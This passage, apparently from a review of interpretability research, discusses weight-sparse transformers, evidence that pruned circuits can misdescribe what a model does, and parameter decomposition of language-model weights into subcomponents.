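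The main drawback of sparse models is reduced capability. At a fixed total size, making a model sparser shrinks its circuits but worsens its predictions. Increasing the total size improves both, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar capability, for both training and use. Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the models interpretable, and they don't expect sparse models to reach frontier capability.

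Gao and colleagues therefore also tried coupling a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained "bridges" that translate activations between the two models at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict a single quotation mark. A similar test on another task worked less well. These results are preliminary and come from a four-layer dense model, but the researchers suggest that such pairs could help in studying interference weights.

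Interpreting a weight in a sparse model still usually involves data. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes Weightpedia, a project in which Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim examine random nonzero weights in the sparse model. They set one weight at a time to zero, measure how much the output changes on many text samples, and look at the samples where the weight matters. They want to understand a weight well enough to write a short program that predicts when it has an effect. This is close to measuring effectiveness, but with far fewer weights to check.

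### Small circuits that misdescribe the model

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple stories. The sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two language tasks. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits looked interpretable, but several tests suggested they didn't describe what the models had been doing.

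Pruning can evidently build a small circuit for a behavior that the model never learned. In one test, the model was given a nonsense task. After a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," it had to produce "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, with "she" and "he", took about 10 nodes.

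The circuits for sensible tasks had problems too. One head attends strongly from the last word to the name in the original model, but attends equally to every word in the pruned circuit. It still works there because the only signals left for it to copy are strong on names and weak elsewhere. Some nodes also changed roles. One was active on male names in the original model but had negative activations on female names after pruning.

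The clearest failure involved sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". Drori pruned using only sentences with one male and one female name, so a circuit could predict the pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. The original model was right on 81% of sentences in which both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 pruning runs with different random seeds, 77 reached the required loss, and many of those produced circuits that used only the second rule. A reader who trusted one of these circuits would wrongly expect the model to choose the wrong pronoun when both names have the same gender.

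Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not sparse training. The weights in a sparse model are the ones it actually uses, but deleting most of the model changes the activations that the remaining weights receive. Normalization makes this worse because it scales up the weakened signal. Freezing the normalization divisors gave much larger circuits, which generalized better in one model and worse in another.

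The replication doesn't directly refute the OpenAI circuits. The models and tasks differed, and Drori set deleted nodes to zero because this gave smaller circuits. Drori later thought that using average values, as in the original work, might have been more faithful, though even a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name would then have needed around 100 nodes. But low loss and small size don't show that a circuit is faithful. The bracket circuit has better support, because its explanation predicted mistakes that the unpruned model then made.

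### Splitting the weights into components

A reader of Drori's post proposed a stricter test, in which an adversary chooses which of the discarded nodes to switch back on. Parameter decomposition builds the same idea into training. It leaves the language model as it is and splits the weights themselves into parts. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum:

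$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top} + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent c reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes one direction, $u_c$. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps it small. An auxiliary network estimates each subcomponent's importance on each token, from 0 to 1. Training pushes most of these values toward zero, while requiring the model's output to stay nearly the same when unimportant subcomponents are partly or wholly removed in any combination. There are too many combinations to test them all, so the method samples some at random and searches for others that change the output most.

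Under this requirement, two subcomponents that cancel each other both count as important if removing them together is harmless but removing either one alone changes the output. The requirement also discourages the splitting that produced 169 connections for "of", because extra narrow copies would spoil the output whenever they were switched back on. When Braun and colleagues made up to eight times as many subcomponents available as in their smallest run, the method used about the same number.

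The method was applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which it decomposed into about 10,000 subcomponents. An average of 205 were important on each token. Keeping only those raises the model's loss from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on how strictly importance is defined. The original model had already reached that range after roughly a tenth of its training. The predictions stayed fairly close to the original's after 20 steps of the search for damaging combinations, but collapsed after 160. Some fragility may be acceptable, because an unlimited adversary could also break a correct decomposition, but the descriptions are still approximate.

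Weights between these subcomponents can explain some of what attribution graphs leave out. Braun and colleagues multiplied the output directions of query and key subcomponents to see which pairs direct attention. One pair interacted strongly at short distances in several heads, which suggested that it makes tokens attend to the ones just before them. Removing that pair's query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing most others had little effect.

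Even this measure needs data to determine its sign, because reversing the signs of both $u_c$ and $v_c$ leaves the subcomponent unchanged but reverses the sign of its product with any other subcomponent. Braun and colleagues choose the sign by checking whether the subcomponent's activation is usually positive or negative on tokens where it matters.

Changing the units doesn't remove interference either. Turner and colleagues note that virtual weights, obtained by multiplying consecutive components through the residual stream, will show similar kinds of interference. They don't measure this interference, but the geometry supports their prediction. Every subcomponent in this decomposition either reads from or writes to the residual stream, so about 10,000 directions share 768 dimensions. Unrelated directions of length 1 would typically have a dot product of about 0.036 in magnitude.

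Braun and colleagues likewise expect that some interactions between activations and subcomponents don't matter. One query subcomponent responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually affects the output only when a word such as "it" or "there" comes before the verb. Its fixed weights to key subcomponents suggested which earlier words to look for, and the importance values on real text showed when the connection was used. Nobody has yet shown that a decomposition like this works on a model close in size to those in everyday use.
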